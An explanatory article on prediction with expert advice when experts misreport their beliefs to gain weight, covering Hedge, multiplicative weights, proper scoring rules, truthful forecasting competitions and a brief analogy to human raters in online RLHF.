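# No-Regret Learning from Strategic Experts, and What It Implies for Online RLHF

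## What is learning from expert advice, and what changes when the experts have motives?

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes decisions in sequence and adjusts as results come in. The algorithm must forecast a series of events using only the forecasts of a fixed group of sources, called experts whether they are people, polling firms or computer models. Some experts are better than others, and nobody knows beforehand which. The standard methods give each expert a weight and cut the weight of those who forecast badly, so the better ones come to dominate. Election forecasting works in roughly this way. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of the website FiveThirtyEight, which combined the numbers of many pollsters and weighted each pollster partly by its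 past performance.

The classical theory treats the experts as honest. But pollsters run businesses that benefit from a high weight, and an expert who wants weight may do better by misreporting its forecast. A similar concern applies to people who compare language models' answers, because developers train the models on those comparisons.

### The protocol

There are K experts and T rounds. Each round concerns one event that either happens (outcome 1) or does not (outcome 0), and runs as follows.

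1. Each expert reports a probability, a number between 0 and 1, that the event will happen.
2. The algorithm forms its own prediction from the reports and the current weights.
3. The outcome appears.
4. The algorithm and every expert incur a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far off the forecast was, and the algorithm updates the weights.

Much of the theory uses the quadratic loss, which is the squared difference between the report and the outcome. An expert who reports 0.8 loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

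An expert's selection probability, or normalised weight, is its share of the total weight. In step 2 the algorithm can either draw one expert at random according to these probabilities and repeat its report, or average all the reports, weighted by the same probabilities. For a convex loss such as the quadratic, the loss of the average is never more than the expected loss of the random draw. For example, if two experts with equal weight report 0 and 1, and the outcome is either 0 or 1, the random draw has an expected quadratic loss of 0.5, while the averaged forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. A guarantee for the random draw therefore also holds for the average.

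The theory makes no assumption about where the events come from, so its guarantees must hold even when the environment is hostile to the forecaster. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, contrasts the weather, which does not work against the forecaster, with spammers, who deliberately change their messages to get past a filter. The guarantees cannot promise an absolute standard of accuracy, because a hostile sequence of events can make every forecast look bad.

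The usual standard compares the algorithm with the best single expert in hindsight. Regret is the algorithm's total expected loss minus that expert's total loss over all T rounds. If the algorithm has lost 230 over 1,000 rounds and the best expert 200, the regret is 30, or 0.03 per round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round goes to zero as T grows, whatever the sequence of losses. An algorithm with ten poor experts can be no-regret and still forecast poorly, because it only has to match the best of the ten.

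### Hedge and multiplicative weights

Two simple update rules achieve no regret. Both start every expert at weight 1 and use a learning rate η, a positive number that sets how strongly one round's result changes the weights. Hedge, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and Freund and Schapire in 1997, uses

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss).

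The Multiplicative Weights Update (MWU) uses

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss).

If two experts report 0.8 and 0.2 for an event that then happens, their quadratic losses are 0.04 and 0.64. With η = 0.5, Hedge raises the better expert's selection probability from 0.50 to about 0.57, and MWU raises it to about 0.59. For small η, the two rules are nearly the same.

Seldin's proof of the guarantee for Hedge follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at K. Write A for the algorithm's total expected loss and B for the best expert's total loss. Each round multiplies the sum by at most exp(−η × the algorithm's expected loss that round + η²/2), so after T rounds the sum is at most K × exp(−ηA + η²T/2). The sum also cannot be smaller than the best expert's own weight, which is exp(−ηB). Put the two facts together, take logarithms, and the result is

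A − B ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/2.

The left side is the regret. The term (ln K)/η comes from learning slowly, since with a small η the algorithm takes a long time to move away from equal weights. The term ηT/2 comes from overreacting to single rounds. Setting η = √(2 ln K / T) balances the two terms and bounds the regret by √(2T ln K). With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 68, or 0.068 per round. With 100,000 rounds it is about 679, or 0.0068 per round. The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so a large panel adds little regret.

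A sharper analysis halves the bound. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022), a paper on a related algorithm, credits Freund and Schapire with the result that η = √(8 ln K / T) gives a regret of at most √((T/2) ln K). Both tunings require knowing T in advance. If T is unknown, a learning rate that shrinks over time does nearly as well, and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a bound of √(T ln K) that holds at every T.

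No algorithm can do better than this in the worst case. Seldin shows this by setting each expert's loss in each round by a fair coin flip. Any algorithm then loses T/2 on average, as does each expert, but when K and T are large, the luckiest of the K experts loses about √((T/2) ln K) less than T/2. Regret compares the algorithm with that luckiest expert. Regret can be lower for particular losses. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) cites a result of Kivinen and Warmuth that for the quadratic loss, with averaged reports and a suitable η, Hedge has regret of order ln K, which does not grow with T. For bounded losses in general, the best rate an algorithm can guarantee is √(T ln K), which is the benchmark for any algorithm that must also handle dishonest experts.

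### Full information and bandit feedback

Hedge needs full information, meaning every expert's loss in every round. Seldin's example is the stock market, where an investor sees the day's price of every stock and can work out what any other portfolio would have earned. A doctor, by contrast, sees how the patient responds to the treatment she gave but learns nothing about the treatments she did not give. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". With experts, it means that the algorithm picks one expert per round and sees only that expert's report. The algorithm must sometimes pick experts who look worse, because otherwise it may never find out that one of them is better.

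The usual solution is to estimate the missing losses. The algorithm divides the chosen expert's loss by the probability with which it chose that expert, and records zero for every other expert. If it picks an expert with probability 0.2 and sees a loss of 0.3, it records 1.5. It records 0 the other 80% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.3, the true loss. Running Hedge on these estimates gives the EXP3 algorithm, whose regret is at most √(2KT ln K). For ten experts over 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 215, compared with 68 under full information. The extra factor of √K comes from the noise in the estimates, which vary widely. If an expert has a 1% chance of selection, the algorithm records zero for it in about 99 rounds out of 100 and a loss as high as 100 in the other. Better algorithms can remove the factor of √(ln K), but none can remove the √K, because the lower bound for bandit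 feedback is of order √(KT).

### Belief and report

Roughgarden and Schrijvers let experts act strategically by splitting step 1 of the protocol in two. An expert first forms a belief, the probability it privately holds, and then chooses a report, the probability it tells the algorithm. The report can differ from the belief.

There is evidence that experts' reports can differ from their beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention the "wet bias" of consumer weather forecasts: forecasters turn a 5% chance of rain into something like 25%, because people dislike being surprised by rain. That bias comes from a wish to please the audience, so it shows that professional forecasters shade their numbers, but not that they do it to be given more weight. The argument that they would do it for that reason rests on the rewards for a good rating. FiveThirtyEight published its ratings of pollsters, and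 a pollster with a low rating could lose future work. Freeman and colleagues also cite the Good Judgment Project, a team in a geopolitical forecasting contest run by the US research agency IARPA. It scored its forecasters and rewarded the top 2% with perks such as paid conference travel, and some of them later got jobs at a spin-off company.

Whether an expert gains by lying depends in part on the loss. A loss is proper if its expected value, calculated with the expert's own belief, is lowest when the report equals the belief. The quadratic loss is proper. Take an expert who believes that an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. If it reports 0.7, it expects to lose

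0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

An expert who assigns probability 0.7 to an outcome but reports 1 has an expected quadratic loss of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. In general, an expert with belief b who reports p has an expected quadratic loss of b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The first term comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and no report can reduce it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is 0.09 here. Some natural losses are not proper, including the absolute loss, which is the distance between report and outcome.

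The quadratic loss is proper, so an expert who cared only about its expected loss would report honestly. But an expert's selection probability also depends on how the other experts' weights change, so Hedge and MWU can reward a false report from an expert who wants to be selected, even when the loss is proper.

False reports also undermine the regret guarantee. Suppose ten experts always believe 0.7, the event happens in 70% of rounds, and all ten report 1. The algorithm can then only predict 1, so it loses exactly what each expert's reports lose and has zero regret. It loses 300 over 1,000 rounds, but would have lost 210 by predicting the 0.7 that the experts believed. Regret does not include this extra loss, which grows by 0.09 per round. Hedge's bound still holds because it applies to any reports, but it compares the algorithm with the experts' reports rather than their beliefs. Roughgarden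 and Schrijvers therefore call guarantees about reported losses "not immediately meaningful".

The quantity of interest is belief regret, the algorithm's total loss minus what the best expert would have lost if it had reported its beliefs. In the example, belief regret is 90 and ordinary regret is 0. Freeman and colleagues point out that belief regret can also be lower than ordinary regret, because a wildly overconfident expert who shades its reports towards 0.5 may report better forecasts than it believes. The algorithm's designer cannot count on this, though, and normally cannot observe the beliefs to check.

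One solution is to design the algorithm so that experts gain nothing by misreporting their beliefs. Freeman and colleagues call an algorithm incentive-compatible, or truthful, if an expert who reports its belief has at least as high an expected selection probability in the next round as it would with any other report. This must hold for every expert and every belief, after any history, and whatever the other experts report in that round. The expectation uses the expert's own belief, which may be wrong, so a truthful algorithm removes the incentive to misreport but does not make experts accurate. The definition covers only myopic experts, who look one round ahead. Forward-looking experts, who care about their weight in any later round, need a stronger condition.

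If the algorithm is truthful and the experts respond by being honest, regret and belief regret are equal, so a bound on one is a bound on the other. A truthful algorithm is also easier for experts who want to do well, since they would otherwise have to study the update rule and guess what the other experts will say.

### Raters as experts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. A human rater typically sees one prompt with two answers and picks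 the better one. Seldin notes that people are much better at comparing two things than at putting an absolute value on either. The most common reward models turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability (strength of A) / (strength of A + strength of B). A score is the logarithm of a strength, so only the difference between two scores matters, and an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. In online RLHF, developers keep collecting comparisons during training, on the current model's outputs.

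Online RLHF collects preferences in something like the protocol's rounds. In each round, a rater submits a judgment that affects what the system does next and may differ from the rater's private opinion. If the developers also place more trust in raters with better records, a rater has weight to gain or lose, as an expert does. The comparison is loose, particularly because no event ever proves a rater right or wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments rather than ground truth, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

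## Why do standard algorithms reward misreporting?

Hedge and MWU can reward a false report even under a proper loss because they divide each expert's weight by the total weight, which depends on both that expert's own report and the outcome.

### A small lie that pays

Freeman and colleagues show this with the first round of MWU under the quadratic loss. Expert 1 believes that the event has a 0.5 chance of happening, and every other expert reports 0. Take three experts and η = 0.5. If the event happens, each rival has a loss of 1 and its weight falls from 1 to 0.5. If it does not happen, the rivals lose nothing and keep a weight of 1. When expert 1 reports p, its expected selection probability in the next round is

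0.5 × [1 − 0.5(1 − p)²] / [2 − 0.5(1 − p)²] + 0.5 × [1 − 0.5p²] / [3 − 0.5p²].

If expert 1 honestly reports 0.5, its weight is 0.875 whether or not the event happens. That is 46.7% of the total weight if the event happens and 30.4% if it does not, for an average of 38.55%. The best report is about 0.533, which gives 47.1% and 30.0%, for an average of 38.57%. Misreporting therefore raises the expert's selection probability by about 0.0002.

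It pays because extra weight is worth more in one outcome than in the other. A little extra weight raises an expert's selection probability at a rate of (rivals' total weight) / (total weight)². At the honest report this rate is 0.28 if the event happens and 0.24 if it does not, so expert 1 gains by giving up some weight in the second case to get more in the first. In general, for an expert with belief b, the best report p satisfies

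p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − b) × (rate if the event happens) / (rate if it does not).

Honest reporting is optimal only when the two rates are equal. In this example, their ratio at the optimal report is about 1.14, so an expert who believes the probability is 0.5 does best by reporting 0.533.

Whether an expert gains by reporting too high or too low depends on the other experts. With one rival instead of two, expert 1 would already hold 64% of the weight if the event happened. Extra weight would add less in that case, so its best report is about 0.49. Hedge also rewards misreporting, as MWU does. With three experts and η = 0.5, the best report is about 0.54. Freeman and colleagues give a similar counterexample for gradient descent, another standard learning method.

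Whether an algorithm rewards misreporting depends largely on what experts are assumed to want. Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that an expert cares about its raw weight, before normalization. Under MWU, raw weight is a linear function of the loss, so the report with the lowest expected loss also has the highest expected weight, and a proper loss is enough to make honest reporting optimal. A proper loss is not quite enough under Hedge, because the exponential function rewards risk. With η = 0.5, an expert who believes 0.7 gets the highest expected raw weight by reporting about 0.75. Freeman and colleagues object that reputation is relative, and that doubling every expert's weight should not make any expert better off. They assume that an expert cares about its share of the total weight, which fits selection better because the algorithm follows an expert's advice in proportion to that share.

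Expert 1 can get the gain of 0.0002 only if it knows what its rivals will report. If they report 1 instead of 0, it loses about 0.0005 by reporting 0.533, about three times what it would have gained. The gain also shrinks quickly as the learning rate falls, roughly with the cube of η in this example. For three experts and 1,000 rounds, balancing the two terms of Hedge's regret bound gives η ≈ 0.047. At that rate, the best first-round lie under MWU is a report of about 0.504, which gains about 0.0000002.

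A high learning rate can greatly increase the gain from misreporting. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters, each selected with probability proportional to its score, where the score is 1 minus the quadratic loss. This is equivalent to one round of MWU with η = 1. One forecaster believes the probability of the event is 0.5 and knows that the other will report 1. If she reports honestly, her selection probability is 3/7 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, because the rival's score is then zero. Her average is 5/7, or 71.4%. Reporting 0.8 raises her selection probability to 24/49 if the event happens and leaves it at 1 if it does not, for an average of 73/98, or 74.5%. This gain of three percentage points is almost a thousand times what she could gain with η = 0.5.

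### When only the best score wins

Competitions often give the whole prize to whoever has the best total score, a rule known as Simple Max. Hedge with a very large η does much the same, since it puts nearly all the weight on the expert with the lowest total loss. Reports can be very distorted in this setting.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three forecasters and one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob has the best score if the event happens and Charlie does if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win, although her forecast is exactly right. If she reports 0 or 1 instead, she wins half the time. Witkowski and colleagues give a case with two forecasters who believe 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the one who believes 0.8 wins only if the event does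 not happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 0.91 would raise that to 80%, because she would win whenever the event happens. It would raise her expected quadratic loss by only about 0.012, so the loss does little to discourage misreporting.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyse forecasters who care partly about a proper score and partly about beating a rival. They find that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. They consider both the best response to an honest rival and what happens when the rival is competitive too. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Well-calibrated forecasters who exaggerate will appear overconfident to anyone who takes their reports literally. A decision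 maker can correct for the exaggeration, but needs to know how competitive the forecasters are.

The effect is stronger when there are many forecasters. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasters who all share the same belief, so none has private information. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own. With enough forecasters, every report is 0 or 1 in any equilibrium where no forecaster randomises. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 0.7 chance. In equilibrium seven report 1 and three report 0, which gives each a 10% chance of winning, and anyone who switched sides would have a lower chance. The average report is 0.7, so an organiser who averages the reports recovers the shared belief, while one who follows a single forecaster gets a 0 or a 1.

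For the result to hold, the number of forecasters must exceed 1 divided by the probability of the least likely outcome. For the event with a 0.7 chance, four forecasters are enough. Ten independent coin flips have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, so the result requires more than 1,024 forecasters. We can therefore conclude little from it about long contests with few forecasters.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that misreporting can help a forecaster win even when the contest covers many events and luck averages out. Suppose that each event is either 90% or 10% likely, that one forecaster knows which, and that her rivals know nothing and always report 0.5. The rivals lose 0.25 on every event. If she reports her beliefs, she loses 0.01 when the likelier result occurs and 0.81 when it does not, so she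 stays ahead as long as fewer than 30% of the events are upsets. If she reports 0.7 and 0.3 instead, she loses 0.09 and 0.49, and stays ahead as long as fewer than 40% are upsets. Shading her reports towards the middle therefore protects her lead, because she wins in every case where honest reports would win, and in some others too.

The incentive persists however many events there are, and Monroe and colleagues prove that no equilibrium in this setting has everyone reporting close to their beliefs. But with 32 events, the informed forecaster's honest reports would already win about 99.9% of the time, so moving her forecasts by 0.2 raises her chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Such a tiny incentive can still distort reports a lot, because she also has almost nothing to lose by misreporting.

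Monroe and colleagues also find a case where Simple Max works fairly well. If two forecasters are closely matched and each is unsure what the other will report, both will report close to their beliefs. Any one event then barely affects who wins, so a forecaster's chance of winning is almost a straight-line function of her score on that event, and a proper score gives her nearly its usual incentive to report honestly. The bound on the misreport shrinks as events are added, but halving it takes about 16 times as many events. Adding events also separates forecasters of unequal skill, and the result no longer applies once one of them is far ahead. Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return when there are more than two good forecasters, since each must then beat the best of the others.

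### Why a better scoring formula does not help

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic competition is strictly truthful. A competition is deterministic if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner, and strictly truthful if an honest report gives a strictly better chance of winning than any other.

The proof is a counting argument. If the other forecasters' reports are fixed, each report a forecaster could make wins her the prize in some set of outcomes. With one event there are only four such sets, because she can win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it does not. So among any five reports, such as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, at least two must win in exactly the same outcomes. If one of those two is her true belief, she has no reason to prefer it to the other. With m events there are 2^m outcomes and 2^(2^m) sets of outcomes. The same argument applies,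 because the number of sets is still finite and the number of possible reports is infinite.

The theorem shows only that no deterministic rule can make honesty strictly better than every other report. It leaves open rules under which honesty is merely as good as anything else. Always giving the prize to the same person is one such rule, but it is useless. Since the theorem doesn't cover randomized rules, Witkowski and colleagues award the prize by a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds.

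A lottery changes how the prize is awarded, but forecasters may want something other than the prize. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that a forecaster may value a high rank more than the prize money, so the incentive to exaggerate would survive. Forecasters can also enter many contests and publicise only the good results. However, reputation does not always encourage exaggeration. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004), a winner-take-all contest drives forecasts too far apart, but forecasters who want the market to think them well informed shade their forecasts towards what everyone already believed if the market expects honesty.

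### Evidence from a basketball contest

The best-known real case comes from Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions. In its March Machine Learning Mania contest, entrants give a probability for every possible pairing in the US college basketball tournament. Kaggle scores them with the log loss, a proper loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, and pays only the top few. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won in 2017. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* puts the field at more than 440 competitors.

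*wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post, reproduces part of an interview with Kaggle in which Landgraf explained his method. He built one model of the games and another of his rivals' entries, trained on entries from 2015. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times and chose the pair of entries that most often finished in the top five, which won prizes. He estimated that this pair had a 25% chance of a prize, compared with 15% if he had submitted his model's average probabilities.

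This is good evidence that a skilled entrant deliberately optimised for the prize rather than for accuracy, but weaker evidence that doing so worked. Both percentages come from his own simulations, and more entries had low losses in 2017 than his model predicted. The 25% is for two entries, so part of the gain may come from entering twice. He also chose his entries from plausible draws of his own model, which is a milder distortion than moving forecasts to 0 or 1. His method is known because he won, and others may have tried something similar and lost. Before the next year's contest, he put his chance of finishing in the top three at about 4%.

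*On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, a blog post by one of the two winners of the 2014 contest, gives further examples. With only 63 games scored, he estimates that giving a probability of 1 to a single first-round upset would have raised the pair's chance of winning in 2014 from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15, under a few assumptions. He also describes a team that picked upsets and finished third in 2016, then finished, or was about to finish, in the bottom 15 in each of the next two years. The pair decided not to pick upsets, although they knew this hurt their chances. They did exploit the final game by entering a certain win for one side of the draw on one of their two sheets and for the other side on the second. He estimates that this roughly doubled their chance of winning.

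## What if the loss that matters is not a proper one?

The misreporting described so far comes from rivalry for weight or prizes. If the loss is not proper, an expert can gain by misreporting even without rivals. Roughgarden and Schrijvers analyzed how much this can harm the algorithm's predictions, in the first formal model to combine strategic experts with accuracy guarantees. Bayarri and DeGroot had asked in 1989 how an expert should report to someone who reweights experts by their forecasts, but they gave no such guarantees.

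### Which updates are truthful

Experts in this model care about their raw weight, not their share of the total. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each expert's raw weight by a positive number that depends only on that expert's report and the outcome. Since an expert's current weight is already fixed, its best report is the one with the highest expected multiplier.

A proper scoring rule is the counterpart of a proper loss that awards points instead of penalties, so an honest report maximizes the expected score. An update is therefore truthful exactly when its multiplier is a proper scoring rule. MWU is truthful under any bounded proper loss because its multiplier decreases linearly with the loss. Its usual regret bound then holds against the experts' beliefs as well as their reports. The multiplier has to stay positive, which excludes the log loss because it is unbounded.

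Truthful updates in this model also resist collusion. A group's total expected weight is a sum of terms that each depend on only one member's report, so the group cannot gain by lying together, even if its members could share the gains. This argument relies on raw weights. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which accepted the paper, doubted that the result would hold if the weights had to sum to 1.

### Why absolute loss produces extreme reports

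Because proper losses are easy in this model, Roughgarden and Schrijvers concentrate on the absolute loss, the distance between report and outcome. An expert with belief b who reports p has an expected absolute loss of

b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + (1 − 2b)p.

The expected loss is a straight line in p, so the best report is always at one end. An expert whose belief is below 0.5 should report 0, and one whose belief is above 0.5 should report 1.

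In their example, one expert believes the event has a 0.49 chance and the other is certain it will happen. If both are honest, the average report is 0.745, which clearly favours the event. But the first expert expects an absolute loss of 0.4998 if it reports 0.49, and 0.49 if it reports 0. It therefore reports 0 while the other expert reports 1, so the algorithm receives an average report of 0.5, a tie.

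A smaller learning rate η does not help under absolute loss. In the MWU examples with quadratic loss, the best lie moved closer to the truth as η fell. With absolute loss, an expert who believes 0.49 reports 0 at any learning rate, because η changes how much weight the lie gains but not which report is best. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish a belief of 0.49 from a belief of 0.01. Allowing raters only to pick one of two answers loses the same information, whatever the loss.

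The extreme reports arise because an expert minimises expected absolute loss by reporting the median of their probability distribution, whereas reporting the mean minimises expected squared loss (Gneiting, 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*). For an event that either happens or does not, the mean is the probability that it happens, but the median is the more likely outcome, so it is 0 or 1.

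The gap between mean and median can make a good forecaster look bad. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always gave the correct mean. Another forecast 0.05 every day. The first had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). The median in this simulation is less than half the mean, and a forecaster who reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that people who ask for a forecast should either announce how they will score it or name the quantity they want and use a score that suits it.

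### Does anyone score experts this way?

Roughgarden and Schrijvers justify the absolute loss by pointing out that FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error. Another NIPS reviewer liked the results but objected to this example. FiveThirtyEight compared a poll's figures with the vote count, which is on a continuous scale, rather than with a yes/no outcome. A pollster whose median forecast is that a candidate will win 52% of the vote therefore minimises expected absolute error by reporting 52%, and has no reason to report 0 or 100. The reviewer thought that performance measures should always reward honesty, and asked for a natural setting in which people use improper losses. The pollster example therefore supports the general worry about ratings better than it supports using the absolute loss for yes/no outcomes.

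The general worry still applies. FiveThirtyEight closed in March 2025, as CJR's *Super Model* (2025) reports, but its founder, Nate Silver, now runs Silver Bulletin, which also gives more influence to polls from pollsters with better ratings, and those ratings depend partly on past accuracy.

The absolute loss is easier to justify when an algorithm must answer yes or no. If the algorithm answers yes with probability q, its chance of being wrong is the distance between q and the outcome, so its total absolute loss is its expected number of mistakes. An operator who cares only about the number of mistakes would want to keep this total low.

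### How much the algorithm loses

The baselines are two standard algorithms that update weights with MWU under the absolute loss. Weighted Majority (WM) is deterministic and predicts 1 if the weighted average of the reports is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With honest experts, its long-run loss is at most twice that of the best expert, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor. If one expert always reports 0, another always reports 1, and every outcome is the opposite of the algorithm's prediction, the algorithm loses 1 in every round, while the better expert is wrong at most half the time. Randomised Weighted Majority (RWM) predicts 1 with probability equal to the weighted average. With honest experts, its long-run loss is at most that of the best expert, so it has no regret.

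Any factor above 1 allows regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the best expert loses 200 over 1,000 rounds, a factor of 2.62 lets the algorithm lose 524. That is an excess of 0.324 per round, which may never shrink.

When experts round their beliefs to 0 or 1, WM can lose four times as much as the best expert would have lost by reporting its beliefs. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's construction, one expert always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and WM is wrong every time. In each round, the correct expert is certain, and the wrong expert's belief is very close to 0.5. Over 1,000 rounds, WM loses 1,000. If the two experts had reported their beliefs, they would have lost about 500 in total, so the better one would have lost at most about 250. The factor cannot exceed 4 in the long run, because WM loses at most twice what the best expert's reports lose, and rounding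 a belief at most doubles its loss.

A truthful version of WM does better in the worst case. It replaces the absolute loss in the weight update with the spherical rule, a proper scoring rule that gives an expert a score of p/√(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome. The expert who believes 0.49 now expects a score of about 0.71 if it reports honestly and 0.51 if it reports 0. The algorithm's long-run loss is at most 2 + √2 (about 3.41) times the best expert's.

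Like the proof for Hedge, this one tracks the total weight. When WM makes a mistake, the experts' weighted average absolute loss is at least 0.5, so with honest experts and the standard update, each mistake removes at least a fraction η/2 of the total weight. The spherical rule gives an expert who reports 0.5 a score of about 0.707 rather than 0.5, so a mistake may remove only a fraction 0.29η. The best expert's weight falls no faster than under the standard update. The guarantee is therefore 1/(1 − 0.707) ≈ 3.41, compared with 1/0.5 = 2 for the standard update with honest experts.

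For the randomised algorithm, Roughgarden and Schrijvers use the Brier rule, which in their version is the same as MWU with the quadratic loss. The quadratic loss is very small for small errors. An expert who reports 0.99 for an event that happens has an absolute loss of 0.01 but a quadratic loss of 0.0001, so an algorithm that averaged such reports could keep losing 0.01 per round while the weights hardly changed. They avoid this by rounding the average report to 0 if it is at most 0.382 and to 1 if it is above 0.618, and otherwise leaving it unchanged.

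The cutoff of 0.382 produces the guarantee. There are two ways to incur a loss:

- If the algorithm rounds to the wrong side, it loses 1. The experts' average absolute loss is then at least 0.618, so their average quadratic loss is at least 0.618² = 0.382.
- If it does not round, it loses some amount x of at least 0.382. The experts' average quadratic loss is at least x², which is at least 0.382x.

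Either way, the experts' average quadratic loss is at least 0.382 times the algorithm's loss, and 1/0.382 gives the factor of 2.62.

The factor of 2.62 proved for the truthful algorithm is worse than the factor of 2 that standard RWM guarantees even when every expert rounds. In the long run, RWM loses no more than the best expert's reports, and rounded reports lose at most twice as much as the beliefs behind them. The truthful algorithm's actual worst case may well be below 2.62, but the proven bounds favour truthfulness only for deterministic algorithms, the case in which Roughgarden and Schrijvers make the comparison.

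### Why truthful algorithms cannot match the honest case

No truthful algorithm of this type can recover the factors of 2 and 1 that are possible with honest experts, because a strictly proper rule and the absolute loss rank experts differently. Suppose an algorithm uses the Brier rule with η = 0.01 and three experts. For 800 rounds, expert A reports 0.5, B reports 0 and C reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the algorithm's prediction. B and C are wrong equally often, so all three experts have an absolute loss of 400. But A's quadratic loss is 0.25 per round, while B and C average 0.5. A's raw weight therefore ends at about 0.135, and B's and C's at about 0.018.

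In the next 100 rounds A reports 1, B reports 0, C reports 0.5, and the outcome is always 0. The algorithm follows A and is wrong every time, because A has more weight than B throughout. Even at the end, A's weight is about 0.049, well above B's. Over the 900 rounds the algorithm has lost 900, which is 2.25 times B's loss of 400.

Every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike has this weakness. It must make an expert who believes 0.5 strictly prefer reporting 0.5 to reporting 1, so on average it scores a report of 0.5 higher than a report of 1 that is right half the time. The size of this advantage determines how large the factor gets, and the factor is at least 2.2 for the spherical rule. If a rule treats the outcomes differently, two experts who take turns being right can end up with different weights despite equal losses, and a similar construction works.

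Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that using an algorithm that is not truthful does not avoid the problem. Economists often show this with the revelation principle, which says that if a dishonest scheme works well, someone can build a truthful one that takes honest reports and alters them as the participants would have. That argument fails here because a report affects both the expert's weight and the algorithm's prediction, so Roughgarden and Schrijvers instead give a direct proof that looks at how each belief translates into a report.

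If two different beliefs lead to the same report, or the higher belief leads to the lower report, the algorithm has lost information, and the factor is at least 2 plus the difference between the beliefs. If reports rise continuously with beliefs, the algorithm is in effect applying a proper scoring rule to the beliefs, and the earlier constructions apply with small changes. The proof does not cover algorithms under which reports always rise with beliefs but sometimes jump. It also assumes that each belief leads to a single report.

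The result also holds for randomised algorithms. Whenever the deterministic algorithm is wrong in these constructions, at least half the weighted advice is wrong, so a randomised algorithm loses at least 0.5. Its factor is therefore at least half the deterministic factor. That half is still more than 1, so the randomised algorithm's regret per round does not vanish.

| Algorithm | Experts' reports | Worst-case factor is at least | Worst-case factor is at most |
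|---|---|---|---|
| WM, standard update | honest | 2 | 2 |
| WM, standard update | rounded to 0 or 1 | 4 | 4 |
| WM, spherical rule | honest, because the update is truthful | 2.2 | 3.41 |
| RWM, standard update | honest | 1 | 1 |
| RWM, standard update | rounded to 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 |
| RWM with cutoffs, Brier rule | honest, because the update is truthful | 1.125 | 2.62 |

### Simulations

The worst cases depend on outcomes chosen to defeat the algorithm, so Roughgarden and Schrijvers also tried random data. A fair coin decides each outcome. Each of ten experts switches between a good state, in which its belief is usually close to the truth, and a bad state, in which its belief is somewhere between 0.5 and certainty on the wrong side. The chance of switching is 10% per round. They ran randomised algorithms for 10,000 rounds with η = 0.01 and averaged 30 runs. Under the standard update, where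 experts round their beliefs, the algorithm's loss settled between 1.15 and 1.2 times that of the best expert, compared with about 1.02 times under three truthful updates. After 200,000 rounds the factors were 1.14 and about 1.003.

These figures measure the harm from rounding more than the quality of the learning. All ten experts follow the same random process, so in the long run they are equally good. An algorithm that simply averaged them would nearly match the best, which is also why the choice among the truthful rules made almost no difference. The factor of 1.14 can be calculated without running the simulation. An honest expert has an average absolute loss of about 0.20 in the good state and 0.75 in the bad state, or 0.474 overall. An expert who rounds loses about 0.08 and 1, or 0.541 overall, and 0.541/0.474 is 1.14. The simulation is good evidence that rounding is harmful when experts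 are often somewhat wrong, but it provides little evidence about how well the truthful updates find the best expert when some are much better than others.

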